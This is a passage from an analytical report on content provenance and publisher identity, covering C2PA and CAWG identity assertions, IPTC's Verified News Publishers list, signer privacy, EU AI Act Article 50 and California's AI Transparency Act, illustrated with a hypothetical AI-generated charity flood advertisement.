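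In *scholarly and technical writings by Daniel Hardman*, a list of papers, Hardman classes certificates as low in cost and assurance and the vLEI as high in both. He says most business needs fall somewhere in between. DIF's *Creator Assertions Working Group* page lists a vLEI task force that meets every two weeks, so the group is taking the idea seriously. For now, an ordinary charity would probably buy a certificate because the vLEI costs more.

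### The Verified News Publishers List

In 2024 IPTC launched a list of certificates belonging to news publishers, with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR as its first members. These publishers would sign manifests themselves, which IPTC (2024) called a key requirement for many media outlets. A broadcaster wants viewers to see its own name on its video rather than the name of the company that made its editing software. C2PA's standard allowed for this by letting validators load extra trust lists alongside the default one.

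The list had a problem from the start because that January C2PA had begun moving to signatures by products. IPTC now tells publishers that only tools can sign C2PA manifests. A publisher can still get its own name on the manifest signature, but it must put its signing system through C2PA's conformance program, as a software company would. IPTC did this, and it signs the images in its blog posts with its own certificate on the C2PA Trust List. A large broadcaster with an engineering department could do the same, but a charity that runs a few appeals a year would be unlikely to.

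For everyone else, IPTC recommends signing with a conforming tool and adding an identity assertion. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a set of slides, gives the example of a file in which a Sony camera or Final Cut Pro signs the claim and the *New York Times* signs the identity assertion. According to IPTC, CAWG has now made the IPTC list one of the standard lists that every compliant validator must support when it checks an identity certificate.

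To join IPTC's Verified News Publisher List, a publisher has to certify that it produces journalism to inform people about current events, and that such news makes up at least 5% of its weekly output in at least one medium. IPTC's *Verified News Publisher List Application Form* measures output by the number of articles of more than 200 words, images, or minutes of audio and video. The threshold is low, and applicants assess themselves. A magazine that mostly publishes recipes could still qualify. The flood charity would qualify only if it also published news.

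IPTC has stricter identity requirements. The application must come from an "authorised officer", usually a member of the organization's top governing body or an employee with documents showing that the body has authorized them. Some organizations can use an existing delegate instead. If IPTC approves the application, it issues a credential that lasts a year. In the first phase of the program, the credential could simply be an email from IPTC's managing director. The publisher then usually generates a key pair and asks a certificate authority for a certificate, which IPTC adds to its list.

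IPTC updated its certificate policy on 2 November 2026 and now accepts DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo as certificate authorities. The name in the certificate must match the name IPTC approved, and two organizations on the list may not use the same common name, which should stop a small outlet from passing itself off as a famous one. The policy also excludes any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organizations, because listing it would make all the vendor's customers verified news publishers. This rule seems sensible because it keeps the publisher's name separate from the toolmaker's.

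IPTC says that it doesn't judge the quality or truth of content from the publishers on its list. Its grounds for withdrawing a credential include false details on the application, use of the keys by someone else and a request from the publisher, but not false reporting. If a listed broadcaster showed the flood picture as news, viewers could identify the broadcaster from its certificate and complain to it or its regulator.

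It is not entirely clear how open the list is. In a December 2024 policy, IPTC said that applications were "not currently 'open'" and that it ranked applicants partly by how easily it could prove their identity, which may favour its own members. In its July 2026 answers, it invited any news publisher to apply, subject to approval. IPTC names eight members on its website: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse (AFP), France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It says more are coming. Even if the number is now several times larger, it is a tiny share of the world's news organizations.

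A publisher's name may also count as verified in one app and unknown in another, even when nothing is wrong with the file, because the apps can use different lists. IPTC built a demonstration page that checks sample files against its own list and a temporary list from the Content Authenticity Initiative. The page can show files that are valid on both lists, only one, or neither.

### Who writes and shows the names in 2026

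Few tools write publishers' names the way IPTC recommends. In July 2026 IPTC listed seven commercial products that conform to C2PA's rules and that a newsroom could connect to its own systems. As far as IPTC knew, only the Trufo Provenance Platform had built-in support for signed identity assertions. Publishers with their own programmers can instead use the Content Authenticity Initiative's free toolkit, which the Initiative says can sign identity assertions with an X.509 certificate and read both certificate and aggregator assertions.

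IPTC expects most of the cost to come from fitting the signing system into a newsroom's daily production, rather than from buying the certificate. The publisher has to sign every version of an image that its website creates for different screens, and stop its content management system and delivery network from stripping out the manifest.

It is hard to establish how many publishers sign routinely, because a publisher needs only a certificate to be on the list. Publishers state on IPTC's application form whether they have made a signed test image and when they expect to first publish signed content. The sample from AFP on IPTC's site is a test image. Among current users of C2PA, IPTC names only one news publisher that signs its regular output, France Télévisions, which signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file. Others may be signing too, but routine signing is still rare. As of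 July 2026, nobody was signing live streams outside demonstrations.

Viewers see even less. According to IPTC, websites and apps do not show Content Credentials by default, although people can install a browser extension that does. LinkedIn is an exception, putting a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials. Clicking the pin shows the tool and the owner of the certificate that signed the content. If the charity had used another company's software and put its own name in an identity assertion, LinkedIn would presumably show the software company as the certificate owner. LinkedIn also strips the credential from the copy it displays, so a user can't save the picture and check it elsewhere. TikTok reads credentials on upload, but uses them to label AI-generated content.

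Specialized checking sites show more. IPTC's Origin Verify shows the full record of a signed file, and Adobe's inspection page displays names from identity assertions. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten showed a proposed design for news publishers on Adobe's page. IPTC's picture of how a news website might present the information to readers is also a mock-up. A donor who checked the flood advertisement on one of these sites would find the charity's name only if the charity were one of the very few organizations that had added it.

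### The privacy objection

Attaching names to pictures can harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and fears a hostile government. The photographer wants viewers to know that the pictures come from a recognized news agency's network. The agency may not want to know which photographer took them, in case a court or government forces it to reveal the name. Another example is a whistleblower who signs recordings with an employer's credential and doesn't want the employer to trace the recordings back to them.

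Signatures can connect a person's works even when they leave out the name. If someone signs a hundred photographs with the same certificate, anyone can see that they share a source, and one photograph of the view from a bedroom window may identify who took the rest. The certificate authority can always recognize a certificate it issued. This problem affects the manifest signature as well as identity assertions, and Paquin points out that a more private identity assertion would leave the manifest's own certificate just as traceable.

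Pseudonyms are one response. An anonymous artist like Banksy could create a certificate without involving any authority and publish the public key on a website. People could then confirm that each new work came from the same artist without learning the artist's identity. But the works would be linked by design, and no third party would have confirmed anything about the artist. This would not help the photographer, whose pictures need the agency's backing. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, which prevents viewers from linking the pictures, but according to Paquin, the issuer can still recognize each certificate.

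Paquin built working prototypes of two stronger methods, but today's C2PA validators can't process the results of either without changes. The first uses a signature scheme called BBS, which would let a photographer hold a credential from the agency and prove membership of its network without revealing anything else in the credential. The second uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, to show that a trusted authority issued the signer's certificate while hiding the certificate itself. CAWG has considered a related idea for version 1.3 of the identity assertion. Software would create a new pair of keys for every file and keep a private record of them, so that the author could later prove having made one file without exposing any others. This was still a proposal in November 2025.

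CAWG's supporters can also answer that identity assertions are optional, and IPTC stresses that nobody is compelled to enter metadata that could endanger the person who supplied the content. But identity assertions might not stay optional in practice. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day signal that content may not be trustworthy, and it expects audiences to become suspicious of content without provenance information. A dissident could still use a credential that names only a product, but if viewers came to expect a person's or publisher's name as well, anonymous witnesses would have to give up some credibility to stay safe.

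The most practical reply is to name the organization but not the individual. IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, formerly of Getty Images, who thinks that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He proposes that a source prove their identity to a trusted intermediary, such as a news organization, which then signs publicly. Paquin's prototypes suggest that Reinitz is too pessimistic about the cryptography, but publishers can adopt his solution now. Newspapers have long protected sources in much the same way, by putting their own reputation behind what an unnamed person told them.

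C2PA allows publishers to redact details from earlier manifests, but many tools don't support this well yet. IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping". Just before publication, the publisher removes all existing C2PA metadata and adds a new manifest containing its identity assertion and only the information it is willing to attest to.

This protects a source, but it also erases the file's history. If the flood charity followed the same advice, it would remove the AI company's manifest, including the signed record that a model had generated the whole picture. An honest charity would put that information back in its own manifest. If a dishonest charity left it out, the donor would have a credential with the charity's verified name and no mention of AI, unless the generator's watermark had survived. She would know whom to ask for her £50 back, but she might not find out that the picture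 was AI-generated.

Naming the organization also doesn't protect every publisher. An underground newspaper may be unable to register as a company in the country it covers, and its editors may be in as much danger as its sources.

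## Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Identity assertions are voluntary, so a charity can leave its name out of the flood picture's credential. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to disclose that AI made or altered certain content. It hardly ever requires anyone to disclose who published the content, and the two exceptions come from official guidance on Article 50 rather than from its wording.

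### Duties, dates and fines

Article 50 gives different duties to providers and deployers. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Under Article 50(4), a deployer must tell the audience when it uses AI to make a deepfake or a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than when people first see or hear the content. Article 50(1), which covers chatbots and other systems that deal with people directly, matters here only because of AI agents.

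Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing. The European Commission gives spellchecking, minor cropping and the blurring of faces as examples. If the designer had used AI only to sharpen a real photograph of the flood, the provider wouldn't have had to mark the result. Adding a family to the roof would not count as standard editing, because it would change what the picture means.

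The duties applied from 2 August 2026, except that providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the end of that grace period. An agency that made the flood advertisement in October with an older generator might therefore have lawfully received an unmarked picture, but the agency would still have had to label it. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but texts written before that date need one if published later.

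A provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. An agency with a turnover of €4 million would face a fine of at most €120,000.

Two documents explain how to comply with Article 50. The European Commission's Guidelines of 20 July 2026 interpret the article, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The other is a voluntary code from June 2026. According to the Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, and the code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

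### Who is the deployer of the flood advertisement?

The AI company is the provider wherever it has its headquarters and whether or not it charges for the generator. It would also be the provider if it had paid another firm to develop the generator and then sold it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. A deployer doesn't need technical control, so the agency can be one even if the generator runs entirely on the AI company's servers. The designer is not a separate deployer, because employees act under the agency's instructions.

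The charity only commissioned the advertisement, so it isn't a deployer either. The agency has to label the picture, but the charity has no duty under Article 50, even though it asks for the money and puts its name on the appeal.

This could change if the charity were more involved, because the exemption covers only clients that leave the decisions about AI to the agency. Approving a finished proof by email probably doesn't count as such a decision. But if the head of fundraising had written in the brief that there was no money for a photographer and the agency should generate something, the charity would have decided that the agency should use AI. If she had also sent the first picture back and asked for younger children, she would have had some say in how the agency used it. Under the nearest guidance, which concerns contractors, an organization remains the deployer if it has a freelancer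 operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. A charity that gave a freelance illustrator a login and a list of instructions would therefore have to label the result itself.

The rule gives a cautious client a reason not to ask how its agency makes pictures, even though the law is meant to increase transparency.

The platform isn't a deployer either, and adding its own label would not make it one. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but can't require it under Article 50. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from deceptive media. Its suggested measures include prominent markings on realistic fakes, whether or not they were made with AI.

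The exclusion for personal use is wide. One of the European Commission's examples is an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. If a supporter of the charity generated her own flood scene and posted it with a link to the appeal, she would not have to label it, even if her post reached more people than the paid advertisement. If she posted it as a volunteer acting for the charity, the charity's duties would apply. The exclusion would not cover a fraudster who regularly collected donations, because the Commission treats regular economic gain as professional activity, but he would be unlikely to comply with the labelling duty.

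A donor who gives in pounds is probably dealing with a British charity and a British agency, but the Act may still apply to the advertisement. Deployers outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output, and posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet is enough. If the agency showed the advertisement only to users in Britain, and a few screenshots reached Ireland through channels it did not foresee or control, it would not have to label the advertisement.

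### What the marking records

The AI company must mark the flood picture regardless of who publishes it. According to the European Commission, the duty focuses on the artificial origin of content, "not on who created the content". The Commission adds that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection, and should delete any other personal data as soon as it is no longer needed for detection. They may use provenance methods such as Content Credentials to comply, but they don't have to keep a full provenance chain, which would record where the content came from and every later change.

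The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical detail. It calls for providers who sign it to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and include a timestamp if the system has access to the time.

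The Code encourages, but does not require, providers to add the name of the AI system, the name of the company behind it and the time of generation. They may also add the model's identifier and version number. For an altered picture, the Code encourages them to record the kind of change, such as the removal of an object. The AI company therefore doesn't have to write its own name in the metadata, though the signature would normally reveal it. The Code's glossary describes a digital signature as a way to verify the provider.

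The Code doesn't prescribe a particular standard for the signed metadata. IPTC thinks only C2PA meets the description. IPTC promotes C2PA to publishers, so it is not neutral, but the drafters also treat signed metadata as the only kind of marking that already has interoperability standards.

The file could still include a publisher's name. Bontcheva and colleagues want providers to keep privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks to include it. Such information should preferably be kept separate from the statement about AI. IPTC reads this as encouragement to use CAWG's metadata assertion for whatever a publisher chooses to add. The charity's identity assertion therefore seems compatible with the Code, though nothing in the Code would prompt the charity to make one.

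An investigator might instead try to identify the agency through the AI company's logs. The Code permits optional logging, but only of output data, and with user controls over what the company stores and for how long. Bontcheva and colleagues state that this creates no general commitment to retain prompts. They also require companies that keep logs to respect the protection of journalists' sources. Such a log could confirm that the company's model made the flood picture without linking it to an account. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes nearly the opposite, which is to embed information about the user in the content. The AI company may also have billing records, which the Code doesn't address.

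The Code also affects what publishers can do with metadata already in a file. Providers who sign must forbid users, in their terms and conditions, from intentionally removing or tampering with the marking, except in good-faith processing that has to replace metadata to keep it accurate and functional. IPTC's "clean slate stamping" removes every earlier manifest, so it could conflict with such terms. The agency and the charity could plausibly rely on the exception if the new manifest repeated that a model had generated the picture, but probably not if it left this out.

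The marking can give the donor good evidence that a particular company's AI made the picture. Under the Code, providers must offer a detection service, normally free, and open it to the general public if the general public may see the content. A user can download the result in a digitally signed form, with a hash of the file and the time of the check, and the donor could attach this to a complaint to a regulator. Providers must also include any additional information from the metadata in the result, and IPTC suggests this might cover details that a publisher supplied. If the charity had signed the advertisement, the AI company's checking service might display the charity's name.

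### What the label tells the donor

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The agency might object that the mother and her children don't exist, so the picture can't resemble them. The European Commission rules out this argument by treating anything that could plausibly exist as "existing". A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it has no potential to mislead. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the rule but stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing" quite far, and a court might not accept it. The agency would still have a weak case, because the flood was a real event.

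The agency's intent also doesn't matter. The test is how the picture would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. The European Commission would let a carmaker show a real car in a generated landscape without a label, as long as the advertisement didn't mislead people about the car. The flood appeal is different because it uses the generated people to persuade viewers to donate.

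Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional need only a less intrusive disclosure. Some advertisements qualify, but only if their nature is clear to the audience. A work that is both creative and informative needs the standard label, and an appeal with a picture that looks like a press photograph would almost certainly need it too.

The standard label must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. People must be able to notice and understand it without using a tool or clicking on anything, so the agency can't rely on the AI company's invisible marking. Neither Article 50(4) nor the European Commission's account of it requires the label to name the deployer. Article 50(5), which covers clarity, timing and accessibility, doesn't require this either.

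The Code offers an icon that deployers may use or replace with an equivalent. Its main element is the capital letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for other text or an interactive layer. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified". The agency would use the "generated" version on the flood picture, perhaps in the top right corner, which Bontcheva and colleagues give as an example of a suitable place.

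The icon looks the same whoever uses it, so a donor who saw it on the flood advertisement couldn't tell whether the agency, the charity or the platform had put it there. The Code encourages deployers to explain in a second layer what the AI has changed, and a task force will look into adding provenance data to that layer. The layer might eventually include the deployer's name, but the drafters don't say that it will. They say the label is meant to inform people only about the content's artificial origin or AI's role in altering it, not about its trustworthiness.

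Deployers who sign the Code must also keep internal documentation of how they label content, in proportion to their size. This may be a general description with some real examples. The agency might include the flood advertisement as an example, but the Code doesn't require it to record who generated each deepfake, who approved it or which client it was for. Signatories must review well-founded reports of missing or wrong labels and correct the labels without undue delay, but the donor would need to know that the agency existed to send it a report.

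### Text that somebody has reviewed

The rule for text is different. A deployer does not have to label AI-generated text on a matter of public interest if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

According to the European Commission, one or more people with relevant knowledge must review the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spellcheck isn't enough, nor is a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies.

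Under the AI Act, editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. The European Media Freedom Act defines the term somewhat differently, as effective control over the selection and organization of content, whether or not national law makes the person in control liable. The European Commission wants the two definitions interpreted consistently but treats the AI Act's as a separate concept that can apply outside the media. For example, a research centre can hold editorial responsibility for its blog, and a listed company for its sustainability report.

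The Commission says the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organization or function should be public and easy to find. Bontcheva and colleagues include a similar commitment. Signatories who aren't already subject to media standards must record the name, role and contact details of whoever is responsible, and publish contact details if these aren't already available. They don't have to document the review of each text.

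Suppose the charity also uses AI to write an article for its website about flood defences and the slow official response, which is a matter of public interest. If a policy officer checks the facts and the charity accepts editorial responsibility, the article needs no AI label, but readers should be able to find out who is responsible for it. The flood picture beside the article needs a label even if the same officer has approved it, because there is no exception for reviewed deepfakes, but the label doesn't have to name anyone.

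| Content or system | Who has the duty | Disclosure about AI | Disclosure of a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any generated image, audio, video or text, with some exceptions | Provider | Machine-readable marking | None |
| Deepfake | Deployer | Label | None |
| Public-interest text without review or editorial responsibility | Deployer | Label | None |
| Public-interest text with both | Deployer | None to readers | Contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility |
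| AI agent that deals with people | Provider, through the agent's design | Notice that it is an AI | The person or organization the agent acts for |

Once a competent person has checked an article, it matters less to readers whether a machine drafted it. But a deepfake of an invented family still looks like a photograph after an editor has approved it. This difference reasonably explains why deepfakes keep the label, though not why the label can be anonymous.

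For text, Article 50(4) requires only that someone hold editorial responsibility. The instruction to publish contact details comes from the non-binding Guidelines and the voluntary Code, so a deployer could argue that an internal document assigning responsibility satisfies the Act. Even a deployer that follows the European Commission's advice may put the details in its website's terms and conditions, although the Commission rejects terms of use as a place for the AI disclosure itself because people often don't read them.

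These rules probably do not cover the charity's slogan, "They are still waiting", because advertising text does not normally count as informing the public on a matter of public interest unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

### Agents that say whom they act for

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings, handling correspondence or buying things. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission says that agents must disclose not only that they are artificial but also the person they are acting for. It cites the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences of what agents do as its reasons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*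 (2026) lists the specific wording on agents among the points of scope that the final Guidelines address.

If the charity used an AI agent to email past donors and answer their replies, the agent would have to disclose that it is an AI and that it works for the charity. The labelled advertisement need not disclose both facts. The agent rule doesn't apply to it because a donor can't have an exchange with an advertisement.

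As with editorial contact details, the legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) is about informing people that they are dealing with an AI system. In the same Guidelines, the European Commission describes the notice as telling people that the other party is not human. A provider that built an agent to say only "I am an AI assistant" could argue that it had complied with the Act.

The duty also falls on the provider, who can build in the disclosure but doesn't know whom each customer's agent will act for. The customer would presumably supply that name, so a fraudster could set up an agent to say it worked for the charity. The Commission suggests a partial answer in a footnote, which says that EU digital identity wallets and the proposed EU business wallets could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and authority. These would resemble a CAWG certificate for conversations, but the Commission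 presents them as one optional method.

### Should creators be left out?

The European Commission bases its position on EU data protection law, especially the principle of data minimization, under which organizations should process no more personal data than their purpose requires. Marking is meant to show that AI made something, and the user's name does not help show that.

The argument is stronger because providers have to mark private pictures as well as published ones. In one of the Commission's examples, a family uses AI to put deepfakes on a Christmas card. The family does not have to label the images, but the provider must still mark them. If the mark held a name or an account number that a public detection service could read, anyone who came across the card could find out who made the images. The same would be true of a dissident's cartoon or a journalist's reconstruction based on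 a source's description.

A name in the provider's marking would also be unreliable. The provider would have to check every user's identity, and in the flood case the marking would name the agency or the designer rather than the charity.

The case against leaving the publisher unnamed is that data protection law protects people, and a charity's name isn't ordinarily personal data. A charity that appeals to the public also has little claim to anonymity. The Commission's wording is about creators, and the creator of the flood picture is the designer or the agency. The argument about minimization gives no reason to leave a publisher unnamed.

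The privacy argument is weaker still for labels. A deployer that added its name to a label would be identifying itself, so nobody would need to collect information about it. The Act already exempts purely personal use, so the remaining deployers act in a professional capacity. An exception could protect the few with good reasons to hide their names, such as a freelance satirist who works under a pen name. For reviewed text, the European Commission is willing to ask for the details of a responsible person, citing public accountability and trust.

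Anonymous labels and marks also make the law harder to enforce. If an official finds an unlabelled deepfake on a page that gives no name, the watermark leads to the AI company, which has done what the law requires. The official must use the platform's account records or some other route to find the deployer, who failed to label the deepfake.

However, a compulsory name would do little to stop an impostor, who would use the charity's name. The name would need to be verified to be useful, and a certificate costs more than many small businesses would want to spend on an occasional generated picture. Honest advertisers usually display their names already. Other laws may also require a name, as the EU's rules on political advertising do for sponsors.

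On balance, the Commission seems right to keep users' names out of automatic marking. Leaving names off the label is harder to defend, at least for organizations, since even an unverified name would give a regulator somewhere to start. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the new rules can strengthen transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies. The rules make providers and deployers accountable for marking and labelling, but they do much less to help the public find out who is accountable for the content.

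### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories to the Code. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI, and the C2PA members Adobe and Amazon are not on the list. These four companies must still mark their output if they offer generators in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

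The deployers that have signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and a number of Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Advertising companies are well represented, including Dentsu and seven McCann offices in south-eastern Europe. This is encouraging for labels on commissioned work like the flood picture, because the agency will often be the deployer.

Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow it. They may also treat compliance as a reason to reduce a fine. According to the Commission, companies that haven't signed should explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

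National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, so it would deal with marking by a company such as OpenAI. National authorities mostly handle labelling. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including a donor who saw an unlabelled picture, although a fine would not get her £50 back.

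National enforcement is only beginning. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 2 December, describes a Polish office, opened on 28 October, as the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report mentions no fine or case under Article 50, which isn't surprising because the labelling duty was four months old and the marking duty for older generators had begun that day. If a donor in Warsaw complained about the flood appeal, the office would have to find out who had decided to use AI before it knew whether to pursue the agency or the charity.

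## The California AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and like the EU rules it leaves the creator's identity out of the marking. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that the state timed the Act's start to match the EU's. In the California Senate press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who chaired work on the marking rules in the EU's Code say the Act was instrumental in helping them define those rules.

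Unlike Article 50, the Act doesn't require deployers to label anything. The Act would allow the agency and the charity to run the flood advertisement in California without mentioning AI.

The legislature has already rewritten much of the Act. The original bill, SB 942 by Senator Josh Becker, became law in 2024. In 2025, AB 853 added duties for platforms and camera makers and delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026. On 30 September 2026, eight weeks after that start, SB 1000 changed the rules for AI companies with immediate effect. A companion bill, AB 2713, revised the platform rules before they took effect.

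### What the hidden disclosure contains

The main duty falls on a *covered provider*, which now means anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Until 30 September, the act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must put a *latent disclosure*, a hidden marking that software can read, into the images, video and audio that its system makes. The act doesn't limit this to files made in California, so files that an agency in London makes with the system would presumably carry the same marking.

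The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) lists four items that the disclosure must convey, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

1. The name of the provider.
2. The name and version number of the AI system.
3. The time and date when the system created or altered the content.
4. A unique identifier.

SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), adds to the disclosure whether the system created or altered the content. It exempts minor modifications such as cropping and sharpening. The Act requires the provider's name, which the EU's Code only encourages, but it does not require the name of the user or the publisher.

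The unique identifier is the only item that might lead to either. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says it identifies the content. Like an asset number in a C2PA manifest, it could lead an investigator to the agency only through the AI company's logs, which the Act doesn't require the company to keep.

From 2029 the disclosure must also record whether the system mainly serves as assistive technology for people with disabilities. Disability Rights California had warned that labelling synthetic voices could reveal a speaker's disability, because some people with conditions such as ALS use them to speak. The legislature responded by exempting these systems until 2029. After that, the new item seems likely to reveal users' disabilities, even though the law avoids naming users.

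### Is a charity's name system data or personal data?

The version of the Act that first took effect divided provenance data into two kinds. *System provenance data* concerned either the type of device, system or service that made the content, or "content authenticity", and had to be "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". *Personal provenance data* contained personal information, or unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. Each provider had to offer a free public tool that recognized content from its own system. The tool had to report any system provenance data it found and withhold any personal provenance data.

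The generator's version number is clearly system data, and the agency's account number with the AI company would probably be personal data. The charity's name is harder to classify, but it is very unlikely to be personal provenance data. California's privacy law defines personal information by its link to a "particular consumer or household", and a charity is neither. The name also isn't information about a device, system or service.

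The charity's name might be system provenance data, since a publisher's verified name arguably relates to authenticity. But the definition also excludes data that points to a particular user. If the agency wrote the prompt, the agency is the user, and the charity's name probably qualifies. If the charity's own staff wrote the prompt, the charity is the user, and its name obviously points to a particular user. The name would then fall into neither category, and the tool could show it or leave it out. An organization that made its own picture and openly signed it would therefore have a weaker claim to be named than one that hired an agency, which looks like an accident of drafting.

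AB 853 had added an exception under which information inside a digital signature did not count as personal provenance data. It defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity that attests to the information" in the signed section. A CAWG identity assertion from the charity fits this definition well, though the Act does not require anyone to make one.

SB 1000 deleted the category of personal provenance data, including the signature exception. The public tool, now called a *disclosure verification tool*, may show personal information only if the person concerned expressly consents after receiving a notice that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. The designer could therefore agree to have her name shown. Showing the charity's name requires no such consent, so an AI company's tool may display it. Whether the tool must display it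 still depends on the definition of system provenance data, which SB 1000 did not change.

Senator Becker's August press release promised more than this, saying that consumers would be able to find out where content originated "and, in many cases, who created it". At the time, the Act required no information about the creator, and its tools had to withhold most of what they might find. Unless "who" means the AI company, the promise holds only for the few files that somebody has chosen to sign in their own name. Becker gave a better description, reported by Piedmont Exedra, when he called the disclosure a "nutrition list" of what went into the content. However, food packets normally also name the company that sells the food, and the Act has no equivalent.

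### Why lawmakers left users out

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 942, reproduces an early draft's definition of metadata, which included "publisher or responsible party" and contact information. The committee's amendments deleted that list, but the draft had only defined the term and didn't require anyone to record a publisher. The draft would also have barred providers from revealing who had used their system to make content later submitted to the detection tool. The committee replaced that rule with the broader ban on showing personal provenance data.

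The committee's analyses don't directly explain why the disclosure omits the publisher, but they suggest two reasons. One is privacy, because metadata can contain personal information about whoever created or modified a file. As with the EU's similar exclusion, privacy is a good reason to omit the designer but a poor reason to omit the charity.

The other reason is the law's purpose. The committee describes a three-step plan to label AI content "fake", label camera recordings "real", and have platforms display the labels. None of these steps involves the publisher's name.

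SB 1000 may even make users harder to trace. Providers can no longer require personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter" for access to their AI systems. Complying with the Act takes hardly any personal information, so on a literal reading an AI company couldn't require an email address. A court might well read the rule more narrowly, because paid services need billing details.

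### Visible labels and licences

The Act originally affected ordinary users directly in one way, by requiring providers to offer them the option of a *manifest disclosure*, a visible or audible notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice had to be clear and, where technically feasible, extraordinarily difficult to remove. It didn't have to name the user. The designer could have included the notice in the flood picture, but she didn't have to.

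SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer the option of a visible label. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. TechNet, a technology industry association, also welcomed the shift away from visible labels, calling them unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

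The Initiative is right that a donor is far more likely to read a label than to upload an advertisement to a checking tool. But removing the option of a voluntary label probably did the public little harm, because such a label helps mainly when the user is honest, and an honest user can still type "Image created with AI" herself. A disclosure duty on deployers, like the EU's, would have helped more.

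The Act also applies to businesses that license an AI system, for example to run it inside their own app. Under the original rules, the licence had to require the business to keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. A provider that learned a business had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the business had to stop using the system. The committee called this a "relatively light touch" towards people who use open-source software, because anyone can alter such software freely.

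Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure that replaced automatic revocation:

1. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the rules has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send it a notice.
2. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to tell the provider which it has done.
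3. If the licensee sends no report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must report it to California's Attorney General.

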